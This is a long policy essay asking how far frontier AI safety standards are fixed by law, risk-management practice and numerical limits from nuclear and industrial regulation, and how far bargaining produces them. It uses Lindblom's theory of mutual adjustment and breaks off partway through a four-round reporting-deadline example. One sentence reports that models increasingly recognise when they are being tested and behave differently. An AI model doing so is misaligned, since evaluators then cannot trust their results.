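# Whether Safety Standards for Frontier AI Exist Before Negotiation or Are Produced by It

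## What a safety standard for frontier AI contains, and what the question asks

A safety standard for frontier AI is a shared statement of what a company must do, or how low a risk must be, before one of its most capable AI models counts as acceptably safe. These standards can be laws, codes that companies sign, or policies that a company writes for itself. Most of the texts date from 2023 or later, and the companies that have to meet them helped to shape them. It is therefore an open question how much of a standard exists before anyone negotiates it and how much the negotiation produces, even though governments and companies often speak of "meeting safety standards" as if the content already existed.

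### Frontier models and how developers test them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model has learned from a very broad body of data, so it can write prose, program software and answer questions in biology. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines a frontier model as one that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear where "sufficiently dangerous" begins, and that its definition is too imprecise for a regulation. Lawmakers needed a more precise definition, and most have settled on one based on the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer (the company that trains and releases the model) can calculate this amount, but it measures danger only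 indirectly.

Developers test a model to find out what it can do. A model evaluation may be a set of exam questions, a software task, or a trial in which beginners attempt something with and without the model's help. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model produce harmful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, warns that test results predict behaviour in real use poorly, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and act differently.

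A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does about the results. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had such a document, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an evaluation organisation that had proposed the idea. Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which the developer commits to add stated safeguards or stop if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy set required safeguards for each level and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

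OpenAI's framework has a threshold called "High" for biology and chemistry. A model reaches it when it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 could. OpenAI commits not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

### Six elements, in one invented rule

Whoever writes a safety standard has to settle six things. An invented rule shows them all:

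1. Coverage: the rule applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
2. Harms: it concerns biological attacks that kill more than 50 people.
3. Risk tolerance: the chance that the model makes such an attack possible must stay below one in 100,000 per year.
4. Tests and safeguards: before release, the company must compare beginners who have the model with beginners who do not, and must block dangerous answers.
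5. Checking: a government institute repeats the trial.
6. Consequences: if the institute finds that the risk is above the limit, the company may not release the model and pays a fine.

Actual texts fill these slots very differently. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares nine of them: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice, the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal by Anthropic. The nine largely agree that a developer should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess its models' risks and reduce them. They agree less on what this procedure is for.

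California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue and models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵, a tenth of that, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models individually. The recent American laws set their harm thresholds at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the EU also counts violations of fundamental rights, serious disruption of infrastructure and damage to the environment.

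The invented rule differs most from real ones in its risk tolerance. American aviation has a real risk tolerance, which allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Federal Aviation Administration, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Instead of a risk tolerance, frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do but not how likely anyone is to use it that way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI at 16 percent for setting a risk tolerance. OpenAI had defined severe harm (thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) but had not explicitly tied its thresholds to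 that definition.

Part of the reason is scientific. Bengio and colleagues report that nobody can yet give robust numerical assurances that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. The trial in the invented rule would not supply the missing number either, because it measures only how much a model helps beginners. The yearly risk also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack and what other obstacles they face.

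The texts also differ on whether developers must use third-party evaluation, meaning testing or auditing by an outside body. SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose whether it did. Illinois requires the evaluation itself, and so does the European code, though the code exempts developers whose model closely resembles one already considered safe or who cannot find qualified evaluators.

The most common consequence is a duty to report. California and Illinois require a report within 15 days of an incident, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The states have not agreed on any duty to withhold a model whose risk is too high. In April 2026 Anthropic voluntarily withheld its model Mythos, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities, from general release. CSIS notes that no authority could have compelled the decision.

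### Three senses of "already there"

The standards profession has long treated a standard as partly a product of agreement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 1976) defined one as a document drawn up with the consensus or general approval of all interests affected by it, and based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. *Standard*, published by Croatia's standards body, HZN, keeps consensus in the definition but puts science in a note about what standards "should" be based on. Both definitions leave room for content that exists before the parties meet, which it can do in three senses.

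A safety standard may exist before negotiation as a written rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and most of the later state bills adopted it. A state legislator drafting a bill in 2025 could therefore use an existing number.

A safety standard may be a settled practice, something experts already do or agree should be done. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve company frameworks, protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in eleven, and capability thresholds in nine. This is good evidence of what the companies have in common but weaker evidence of expert agreement, because the overlap may reflect the companies' shared interests as well as their shared technology.

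Ziosi and colleagues divide the field's unsolved problems more finely, into those where scientific consensus is missing, those where frontier practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do it badly. Standard-setters can appeal to settled practice only for the third kind, which includes the uneven use of risk criteria across companies. Modelling complex risks with little historical data falls under missing consensus, so a standard-setter will not find an accepted method for it.

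Or the content may be a fact about the hazard, which a good rule would track. Whether a given model enables a beginner to make a known pathogen is true or false regardless of what anyone has signed, but that fact alone does not determine the rule. In the first edition of their joint guide to safety in standards, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC stated that "there can be no absolute safety" and separated evaluating the risk from judging the safety. An evaluation can be right or wrong about the world, but a judgement of safety requires a tolerable level of risk. Electropedia's *tolerable risk* (2013), an entry in the official electrotechnical vocabulary, defines that as risk accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society".

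### Telling found content from bargained content

Negotiated content depends on who bargained, and with what power and information. Three questions help to separate it from content that was already there.

Whether a standard existed before a negotiation is the easiest question to answer, but the answer is also the easiest to misread. The 10²⁶ figure was already a written rule before the state legislatures took it up. That does not make it a finding, because the earlier rule may itself have come from a bargain.

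*Would other parties have reached the same text?* Comparing jurisdictions comes close to testing this. California and the EU set coverage thresholds that differ by a factor of ten, so that number clearly depended on who was choosing. Where the two texts agree, the agreement is weak evidence that other parties would have reached the same result, because the texts have overlapping authors. CSIS traced much of the convergence to the same people and firms working in several places at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's failed bill SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the European code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair in the European process and a co-author of California's expert report. The companies giving their views were also largely the same.

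Evidence can test only some parts of a safety standard. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. If evidence showed that they are, it would count against any threshold based on size. But no experiment could establish that a law should set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths rather than 100, and state bills have used both numbers.

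The answers differ between elements of the same standard because the elements have different purposes. A test is supposed to detect what a model can do, so a test that misses an ability the model has is a bad one, even if every party approved it. The list of harms expresses what a society wants protection from, and measurement can inform that list without settling it. Checking compliance is partly a matter of measurement, since researchers can study whether companies grade themselves too leniently, but somebody still has to decide who pays for an outside evaluator and how much of the model that evaluator sees.

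Both sides of this split can appear in a single sentence. OpenAI's "High" threshold compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021. A well-run trial could measure the gap, but no trial could show that 2021 is the right baseline or how large a gap is "meaningful". In the versions that METR compared, Anthropic wrote of "significantly" helping people with basic technical backgrounds, and Microsoft wrote of a "meaningful uplift" for people with a technical education. All three companies were worried about roughly the same kind of person, which suggests a shared view of the hazard. But they used only words like "significantly" and "meaningful" to specify how much help should trigger safeguards, and a negotiator would contest that amount.

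### The parties and what each can withhold

CSIS interprets developers' preference for light frameworks as a desire for rules that are flexible enough to fit their own products and that leave decisions in their hands. Their main means of pressure is knowledge. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up in development and how it did on internal tests, and they often have more capable systems in-house than the public has seen. This is an information asymmetry, in which one party knows things relevant to a decision that another does not know and cannot easily check. Developers can also apply pressure by withholding access to a model, refusing to sign a voluntary code, or keeping a product out of a market.

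Legislatures want to protect citizens without driving away an industry they hope to host. They can impose duties or refuse to pass a bill, and the US Congress can also override the states. Agencies want rules they can enforce. According to Anderljung and colleagues, a legislature might give agencies the power to demand information, name and fine offenders, and grant or revoke licences. These powers all depend on knowing what is happening inside the companies. Agencies may also use powers created for other purposes, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls to bar people who were not American citizens from two Anthropic models.

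Testing institutes include public bodies, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, and private ones such as METR. They want early and deep access, and they can refuse to give a favourable finding. Their position is awkward where testing is voluntary, because the company can refuse them access. Civil society, meaning advocacy groups, academics and consumer organisations, generally has neither the data nor the power to grant permission. It can withhold approval and publish poor ratings. For example, SaferAI, a nonprofit, rated companies' risk management and gave the best performer 34 percent.

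None of these parties can write the standard alone, and none is in charge of the others. The political scientist Charles Lindblom called this kind of coordination partisan mutual adjustment.

### What compliance proves

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which models with serious security implications would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to models. Early access may help officials learn about a model, but proving it safe would require a sound measurement of its risk and a limit to compare that measurement with.

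Complying with a rule is evidence about whether a model is dangerous if the rule tracks the hazard well. But if the parties chose the rule because they could all accept it, compliance shows that a developer kept its side of an agreement and is much weaker evidence about the danger. A kept agreement is still useful because it makes a company's conduct predictable and gives outsiders something to hold it to.

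Anthropic's record shows that compliance with a standard can change when safety does not. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval in its policy ended. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months on the ground that rushed tests are worse, which may well be right. A four-month gap between tests, which would have broken the old policy, now complied, but the new interval did not itself make the model safer or more dangerous. Whether six months is short enough depends on how fast dangerous abilities grow, which is a fact about the hazard.

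In May 2026 the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, this time to track the threat more closely. An outsider would need to see the underlying evidence to tell whether such a change corrects the threshold or relaxes it. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there was no established mechanism for validating developers' decisions to accept a risk before release, and no standardised external audit of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

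## Duties, risk-management rules and risk limits that exist before any bargaining

Much of the material for a frontier AI safety standard already exists. A developer that releases a model today owes a legal duty of care to the people the model might injure. It can follow published procedures for managing risk, and regulators of other dangerous industries have set numerical limits on how often a catastrophe may happen. If these duties, procedures and limits together determine what counts as safe enough, later negotiations only fill in details.

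### The duty of reasonable care

Under tort law, the law of civil wrongs, people are liable for negligence when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. This rule applies to a new technology without any new statute. As the legal publication Lawfare explains, the duty does not come from a contract, and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concludes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. Negligence also covers conduct that product liability may miss, such as careless use of a model inside the company or failure to protect the model's weights from theft.

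An industry cannot settle the content of this duty by agreeing on it. The classic authority is a case about two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, which were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank the last barge in each tow. Arlington broadcast two weather forecasts a day by radio, but the tugs' receivers, which belonged to the masters, did not work. Four other tows, whose masters had heard the morning forecast or something like it, took shelter in time. The owner of the lost barges sued the tugs. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with receivers, so the tugs' owner could point out that the trade had not generally adopted them.

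In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held that common practice does not settle what care the law requires. Common practice is usually prudent, he wrote, but a whole trade may be slow to adopt new devices, and "Courts must in the end say what is required." A good radio receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable, and a tug towing half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of some dangers. The court held the tugs liable. The opinion also found that there was no custom on receivers, since some tugs had them and some did not, so Hand's statement about custom went further than the case needed.

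The twelve company safety frameworks that METR compared are a custom in Hand's sense. A court could treat them as evidence of what developers are able to do and still find that all twelve companies had done too little. To that extent, the duty of care is a standard that developers cannot bargain down among themselves. But the tugs' owner learned only in 1932 what reasonable care had required in 1928. A developer deciding whether to release a model knows in advance only that it must take precautions suited to the foreseeable risk. The duty does not specify which precautions to take or how much risk may remain.

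Negligence has gaps as well. In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI sales agent malfunctions and defrauds a customer. Current doctrine would probably leave the customer without a remedy, because the duty covers purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. More seriously for frontier AI, the prospect of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks that society depends on them to find. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for tort liability but concludes that regulation before harm occurs is also urgently needed.

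### Procedures without a risk level

Published standards are more specific about what a careful company does. ISO 31000, the general international guideline on risk management, describes a cycle in which an organisation sets its risk criteria, identifies and analyses its risks, compares them with the criteria, treats those that are too high and monitors the results. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems, and an outside body can certify compliance. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in January 2023, divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is non-binding. NIST calls it a "living document" and plans to review it regularly with public input (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025, *Lessons from complexity theory for AI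 governance*).

A legislator could copy any of these procedures, but none of them specifies an acceptable level of risk. ISO 31000 leaves risk criteria to the organisation, and NIST states that its framework does not prescribe risk tolerance. So two developers could follow the same procedure and release models with very different risks.

Lawyers disagree about how much force such texts already have. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary standards carry legal force through tort law, because American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice and could look to NIST's framework to decide what is reasonable. In *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, however, Hurwitz and Lu (2026) surveyed reported court decisions and found that compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive and that breaking one was rarely enough by itself to establish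 liability. Courts treated standards mainly as evidence, and the parties often disputed whether a jury should hear it. On this account, a plaintiff could use a developer's failure to follow NIST's framework against it, but a developer that did follow the framework would still have to show that its precautions were reasonable.

Hurwitz and Lu also observe that AI has reversed the usual order, in which standards follow accidents. Railway accidents were producing lawsuits by the middle of the nineteenth century. Industry associations then developed technical standards for couplers and brakes based on what accidents had taught, and these standards later entered federal law. The AI standards were written before there was much experience to draw on, so they are weaker evidence of settled practice than their official form suggests.

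### Limits from nuclear power and heavy industry

Other industries have the numerical risk limits that these procedures lack, but setting them can take decades, as it did in American nuclear regulation. In 1954 Congress required the regulator to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, but left it to define the term. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) recounts that officials at first judged reactors on cautious engineering assumptions, without stating how much risk they were accepting. Nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk until 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the commission's advisory committee drew up trial limits, and the commission adopted its final goals in 1986.

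Under the NRC's goals, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of sudden death that people near a plant already face from other accidents. Plant operation should add no more than 0.1 percent to their risk of dying of cancer. If ordinary accidents kill one person in 2,000 each year, for example, the first goal limits deaths from reactor accidents to one person in two million each year.

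Reactor science did not determine that fraction, and the NRC history describes setting such criteria as a "predominantly social and political task". In its trial limits of 1980, the advisory committee compared nuclear power with coal and estimated that coal pollution would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours generated. It set the upper limit for cancer deaths from a nuclear plant at 10 for the same output, the bottom of that range, and gave slightly more weight to accidents that kill many people at once. Before the commission settled on 0.1 percent, many industry commenters had argued for 1 percent. The 1986 policy was not a regulation either, although it influenced later decisions about whether to require improvements at existing plants.

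Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a more general scheme. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions by yearly risk of death. A risk above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A risk between these limits is tolerable only if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

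"Reasonably practicable" means that the company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in its 2001 cost-benefit analyses. A measure that would probably save one life and cost £1.5 million might still be compulsory, while one that cost £100 million would probably not be. Of all the inherited rules, this one may be the easiest to apply to AI, because it needs no fixed limit on risk. If a cheap filter blocks dangerous answers, a developer should use it, whatever the total risk of the model. A regulator would still have to estimate how much risk the filter removes. Where such estimates are hard to make, British companies mostly follow established good practice, which in AI means what developers already do.

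HSE wrote the first version of its guidance on nuclear risks on Sir Frank Layfield's recommendation. It recalled that many experts at first thought such figures too uncertain, and too hard for ordinary people to grasp, to be used in public debate. HSE says the boundaries between the regions come from "much deliberation and negotiation". These boundaries rarely decide a case. Even in construction, a dangerous trade, about one worker in 21,000 was killed in 1999/2000, far below the limit. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for adventure centres because the public wanted them, even though the past risk of death was low.

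HSE's procedure for hazardous chemicals at work separates the factual part of a limit from the bargained part with unusual clarity. For some substances, scientists can identify a dose below which they see no harm, and a scientific working group then recommends a limit with a safety margin. For others, such as many substances that cause cancer, nobody can identify a safe dose, so a second committee weighs health against cost and bases the limit on what good practice can achieve. Employers and employees have representatives in both groups, so interested parties take part in the scientific stage too.

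Developers' capability thresholds resemble exposure limits for substances with a safe dose, since they assume that a model below a certain level of ability needs no special safeguards. If the help a model gives attackers instead grows gradually with its ability, the better comparison is the procedure for substances with no safe dose, and somebody has to weigh the cost.

### The 50-death criterion applied to a model

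HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 a year. American state laws also use 50 deaths in defining a catastrophe, but they don't specify a frequency.

Suppose a regulator applied the British criterion to a model that might help people carry out biological attacks. The yearly frequency of deadly attacks that the model makes possible is roughly

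F = N × (p₁ − p₀)

where N is the number of serious attempts each year by people who can use the model, p₁ is the chance that an attempt with its help kills at least 50 people, and p₀ is the chance that the same attempt would do so without it. (The formula ignores people who would not have tried at all without the model.) The criterion requires F to be no more than 1/5,000.

If there are 10 serious attempts a year, the model may raise the chance of success by at most one in 50,000. If there are 1,000, it may raise it by at most one in five million. Developers' trials with beginners measure something related to p₁ − p₀, but they cannot detect differences this small. If nobody in a group of *n* people succeeds, researchers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of one in 50,000, a trial would therefore need about 150,000 participants.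 The trial would also have to stop far short of a real attack, so researchers would need a separate estimate of how often success in a laboratory leads to 50 deaths.

N is even harder to estimate, because testing the model can't measure it. It depends on how many people want to kill at this scale, how many of them get past the developer's safeguards and how many the police catch first. Developers therefore lack an estimate of F, the yearly probability that the model makes such an attack possible. Chemical plant operators can calculate the equivalent figure from records of how often valves and tanks fail, but frontier developers have no comparable record of failed and successful attacks.

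The regulator would also have to decide what the limit applies to. HSE applies it to a single industrial activity, such as all the chemical manufacturing and storage that one company runs on one site. For AI, the unit could be a model, a developer or the whole industry. If the limit applied to each developer, and the twelve companies with safety frameworks all ran exactly at it, their combined frequency would be about one in 400 a year.

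The criterion came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of hazardous industrial installations stood close to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable. HSE based its figure on that judgement and warns that the figure may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-hazard sites, inspectors do not enforce reductions in purely societal risks, and companies should voluntarily make the cheaper improvements in the short term.

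### Reading a limit from society's behaviour

Canvey Island suggests that a limit can be found without a new negotiation by looking at the risks society already tolerates. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, turned this into a general method in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr reasoned that societies adjust their technologies by trial and error until risks and benefits reach a balance people accept, so historical death rates should show where that balance lies. Starr concluded that people accept risks they choose for themselves that are about 1,000 times greater than the risks they accept when others impose them, for a similar benefit. Starr also used the method to set a benchmark for nuclear power, based on the roughly four deaths a year associated with conventional electricity for each million-kilowatt power station.

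If the method worked, risk tolerance would exist before anyone bargained. The method works only if people knew about the risks they lived with and had a real chance to refuse them. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, a commentary on Starr's work, noted that surveys could also find society's preferences. In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked members of a civic group in Oregon, and their spouses, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The respondents considered many existing risks too high, so people had evidently lived with these risks without finding them acceptable.

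In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff and colleagues objected that no level of risk is acceptable in itself. People choose between options, and risk is only one feature of each, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on the decision and its alternatives. A treatment that kills one patient in a hundred may be a good choice for someone who would otherwise die, but a bad one once a safer drug exists.

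The objection is especially strong for AI because developers can release a model in several ways. Suppose giving everyone access to a model carried a risk of one in 5,000 a year. A regulator might accept that risk if the only alternative were to lose the model's medical uses altogether. It would be much harder to accept if giving access only to vetted researchers kept most of the medical benefit at a tenth of the risk.

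Part of Starr's argument still holds. The finding that people want more protection from risks they did not choose fits HSE's limits, which are ten times stricter for the public than for workers. The victims of an AI-assisted attack may never have used AI, so the finding points towards a strict limit, although it does not determine the figure.

### Thresholds and expert agreement

Researchers have also tried to develop risk limits for frontier AI directly. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm, with the capability thresholds that developers use. They considered risk thresholds more principled, since risk is what people ultimately care about, but found estimates of AI risk too unreliable to base release decisions on. They proposed that developers set risk thresholds,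 use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. In the example above, a developer would start from one in 5,000, make its best guess at N, and work out how much help a model may give.

That still leaves open how good the evidence must be before anyone acts on it. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators who wait for complete evidence may get it too late, and would let them tighten a safety standard based on interim red-teaming results. They reason that the harm from delay can multiply when a failure spreads through connected systems, while the burdens of extra safeguards usually just add up. Critics of such precaution object that it gives up too many of the benefits of new technology. Which side is right depends on how connected the systems are and how fast a failure would spread, and Kolt and colleagues leave specific thresholds to future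 research.

Experts agree much more about what developers should do. For a survey published in 2023, Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people from AI companies, universities and civil society to judge 50 practices, and 51 replied. About 98 percent agreed, at least somewhat, that companies building very advanced AI should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission third-party audits, restrict unsafe uses and red-team their systems. In 2024 Risto Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts about 27 measures for reducing large-scale risks. Incident reporting, pre-release third-party audits and pre-release risk assessments ranked highest, with more than 60 percent agreement in every risk area the survey covered.

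Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a similar list in 2023: risk assessments, outside scrutiny, release decisions based on the assessed risk, and monitoring after release. This agreement is the best evidence that some settled practice existed before the main negotiations. However, the samples were small, and the sources are less independent than they look, because Schuett and Anderljung worked on the 2023 survey, the 2023 proposal and the 2024 paper on thresholds. The agreement is also about which activities a developer should carry out, and experts who all favour testing for dangerous capabilities can still disagree about which result should stop a release.

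### Fixing the standard first

Some advocates of mandatory licensing want the safety standard to be non-negotiable. A regulator would set it in advance, an independent auditor would check each model against it, and the regulator could block any model that failed. A developer could win approval only by producing better evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is below a defined limit. Advocates expect this demand for evidence to produce the missing safety science. They point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power had no mature safety science when regulation began.

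Nuclear history supports part of this argument. Congress imposed a safety standard in 1954, before methods for measuring reactor risk existed. But the standard had no numerical limit for 32 years, and the commission adopted one only after a method of measurement had been developed, a serious accident had occurred and the public had commented. The licensing proposal also lacks a numerical limit, since its advocates have not settled what probability of what harm, over what period, should block a release. They would also let an expert committee tighten or relax the limits after public comment, and developers could use that process to press for looser limits, as the nuclear industry did. The proposal would still change the negotiation, because a company with a finished model waiting for approval could no longer argue about the limit for that model.

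The table shows, for each element of the invented rule in the previous section, what already exists that a negotiator could use and what would still be missing.

| Element | Inherited | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A duty of care on every developer whose activities foreseeably endanger others | A rule for which models need stricter treatment |
| Harms | Physical injury and property damage under negligence law; HSE's category of accidents that kill 50 or more | Clear cover for economic and emotional harm; a decision on whether to count harm per model, per developer or across the industry |
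| Risk tolerance | HSE's one in 5,000 a year; the NRC's 0.1 percent; the rule of reasonable practicability | A limit chosen for AI, and an estimate of yearly risk to compare with it |
| Tests and safeguards | ISO and NIST procedures; broad expert support for risk assessment, dangerous-capability tests and red-teaming | The test result that should stop a release, and the amount of evidence needed |
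| Checking | Courts, after an injury; certification of a company's management system; expert support for third-party audits | An accepted way to verify a model's risk before release |
| Consequences | Damages for negligence | A general power to stop a release before anyone is hurt |

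## How partisan mutual adjustment produces policy

Inherited duties and procedures do not settle how much risk an AI model may pose or which test result should stop its release. Charles Lindblom, who taught at Yale, spent much of his career explaining how parties settle such questions when none of them is in charge. He began with *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), developed the theory fully in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965), and defended and partly revised it in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979).

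### Choosing ends and means together

Lindblom's 1959 essay opens with an official who has to make policy on inflation. By the textbook method, the official would list and rank every value at stake, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then work out how well every possible policy, including abolishing markets or abolishing all public controls, served those values. Lindblom thought that in practice officials pursue a simple goal such as steady prices, keep a few others in mind, and compare a handful of policies that differ slightly from the current one, an approach known as incrementalism.

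One reason is that no one can carry out the textbook method. Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons it required for the US federal budget, which then ran to 2,000 pages. Even an official who could make them would face another difficulty, because people often do not know what they value until they have to choose. Few analysts can say how much inflation they would accept for a given fall in unemployment, yet they can choose between two policies that offer different amounts of each. Lindblom compared them to a car buyer, who does not first decide how much speed matters relative to looks, and may not think about looks at all until choosing between two cars.

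The same is probably true of risk tolerance. A legislator may have no idea how many months' delay to a medically useful model would be worth a small cut in the chance of a disaster. But the legislator can choose between a draft law that requires three months of outside testing and one that does not, and only then has something like a view on the trade-off. Fischhoff and colleagues similarly argued, from research on risk, that acceptability depends on the available options.

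If Lindblom is right, a legislature will largely decide how safe frontier AI must be while arguing about how to make it safe. It cannot agree on the standard first and then leave technicians to find the means.

### Agreement on a policy without agreement on values

People who disagree about values can still agree on what to do. Lindblom's 1959 essay gives the example of old-age insurance in its section *The Test of 'Good' Policy*. Liberals in Congress apparently supported extending it because they wanted stronger federal welfare programmes, and conservatives because they wanted unions to stop demanding private pensions. Labour mediators similarly reported that employers and unions who could not agree on any principle for settling a dispute could still agree on a settlement.

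Lindblom concluded that where people do not share objectives, the only practicable test of a good policy is that they agree on it. He argued that testing a policy against its aim also depends on agreement, because the aim has no authority apart from people's agreement to pursue it.

That answer suits only the parts of a safety standard that evidence cannot test, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Lindblom left room for the testable parts in a footnote to the 1961 paper, where he suggested that the rationality of a complex public decision may depend on how accurately the decision-maker predicts its results. So even on his account, agreement can settle what a safety standard is for but cannot make the safeguards work.

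### The ways parties adjust

A partisan, in Lindblom's sense, is anyone who pursues their own aims without first agreeing on common ones. He claimed that partisans can coordinate their decisions with no one in charge. Education Evolving's *Resisting Comprehensive Action* gives the example of people on a busy pavement, who avoid colliding without anyone directing them.

The 1965 book lists twelve ways of carrying out partisan mutual adjustment, which fall into two groups, adaptive and manipulated. Scharpf and Mohr (1994) examined them critically in *Efficient Self-Coordination in Policy Networks*.

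In the adaptive forms, a party changes its own plans without trying to change anyone else's. Under *parametric adjustment*, it takes other parties' decisions as given and ignores how its own choice will affect them. International telecommunications committees with overlapping work have coordinated in much this way, with the committee furthest ahead defining its standard and the rest fitting theirs around it. Under *deferential adjustment*, a party avoids harming the others' interests. German ministries, for example, have usually designed proposals so that no other ministry would object, because the cabinet was reluctant to act while ministries disagreed.

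In the manipulated forms, a party tries to change what others do. It may argue from the other side's values, as a senator who wants lower taxes might with a colleague who likes high spending. It may bargain, which for Lindblom meant exchanging threats and promises. The US Army Engineers and the Reclamation Bureau produced a joint plan for the Missouri River by exchanging promises. A party may also compensate someone for a loss, trade favours, or get a third party to apply pressure. It can also act first and leave the others to adapt, which Lindblom called *prior decision*.

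Scharpf and Mohr doubted that any one of these methods reliably leaves people better off. Parametric adjustment can go round in circles or end badly for everyone, as when competing unions each raise their wage demands in response to the others and inflation cancels the gains. Deference avoids such spirals but blocks most change. Suppose that proposals are random and the parties' interests are unrelated, so that each party is as likely to gain from a proposal as to lose. The chance that a proposal which suits one party is also acceptable to all the others is

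p = 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

where n is the number of parties. With three parties it is one in four, and with ten it is one in 512.

Compensation allows some proposals to pass that would otherwise fail, because those who gain can pay those who would object. It also makes negotiation slower and more laborious as the number of participants grows. In Scharpf and Mohr's computer simulations, a combination of methods produced relatively large gains with a moderate amount of negotiating. A fairly small coalition worked out a proposal together, then had to win the consent of everyone outside it, with compensation where necessary.

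### A reporting deadline in four rounds

Suppose a government wants developers to report serious safety incidents, such as a model helping someone attack a hospital's computers. The agency in charge wants reports within three days so it can warn other possible targets. The largest developer wants 30 days because its engineers need time to find the cause. A campaign group wants reports within 24 hours and a public register.

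In the first round, the developer announces a voluntary policy of reporting within 30 days and hires staff to run it before the agency has published anything. The agency takes this as given and drafts a deadline of 10 days instead of three. It also leaves data theft out of the rule in deference to the national cybersecurity office, which already has its own reporting rule.

In the second round, the campaign group has no leverage over the developer, so it persuades a legislator to introduce a bill with a 24-hour deadline. The developer warns that under such a law it would report the bare minimum and launch its new models in other countries first.

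In round three, the agency proposes a trade. The developer must send a short notice of what happened within three days and a full report within 30 days. In return, nobody may use the short notice as evidence against the developer in court. The campaign group gives up the register in exchange for a yearly public count of incidents at each company, and the legislator withdraws the bill.

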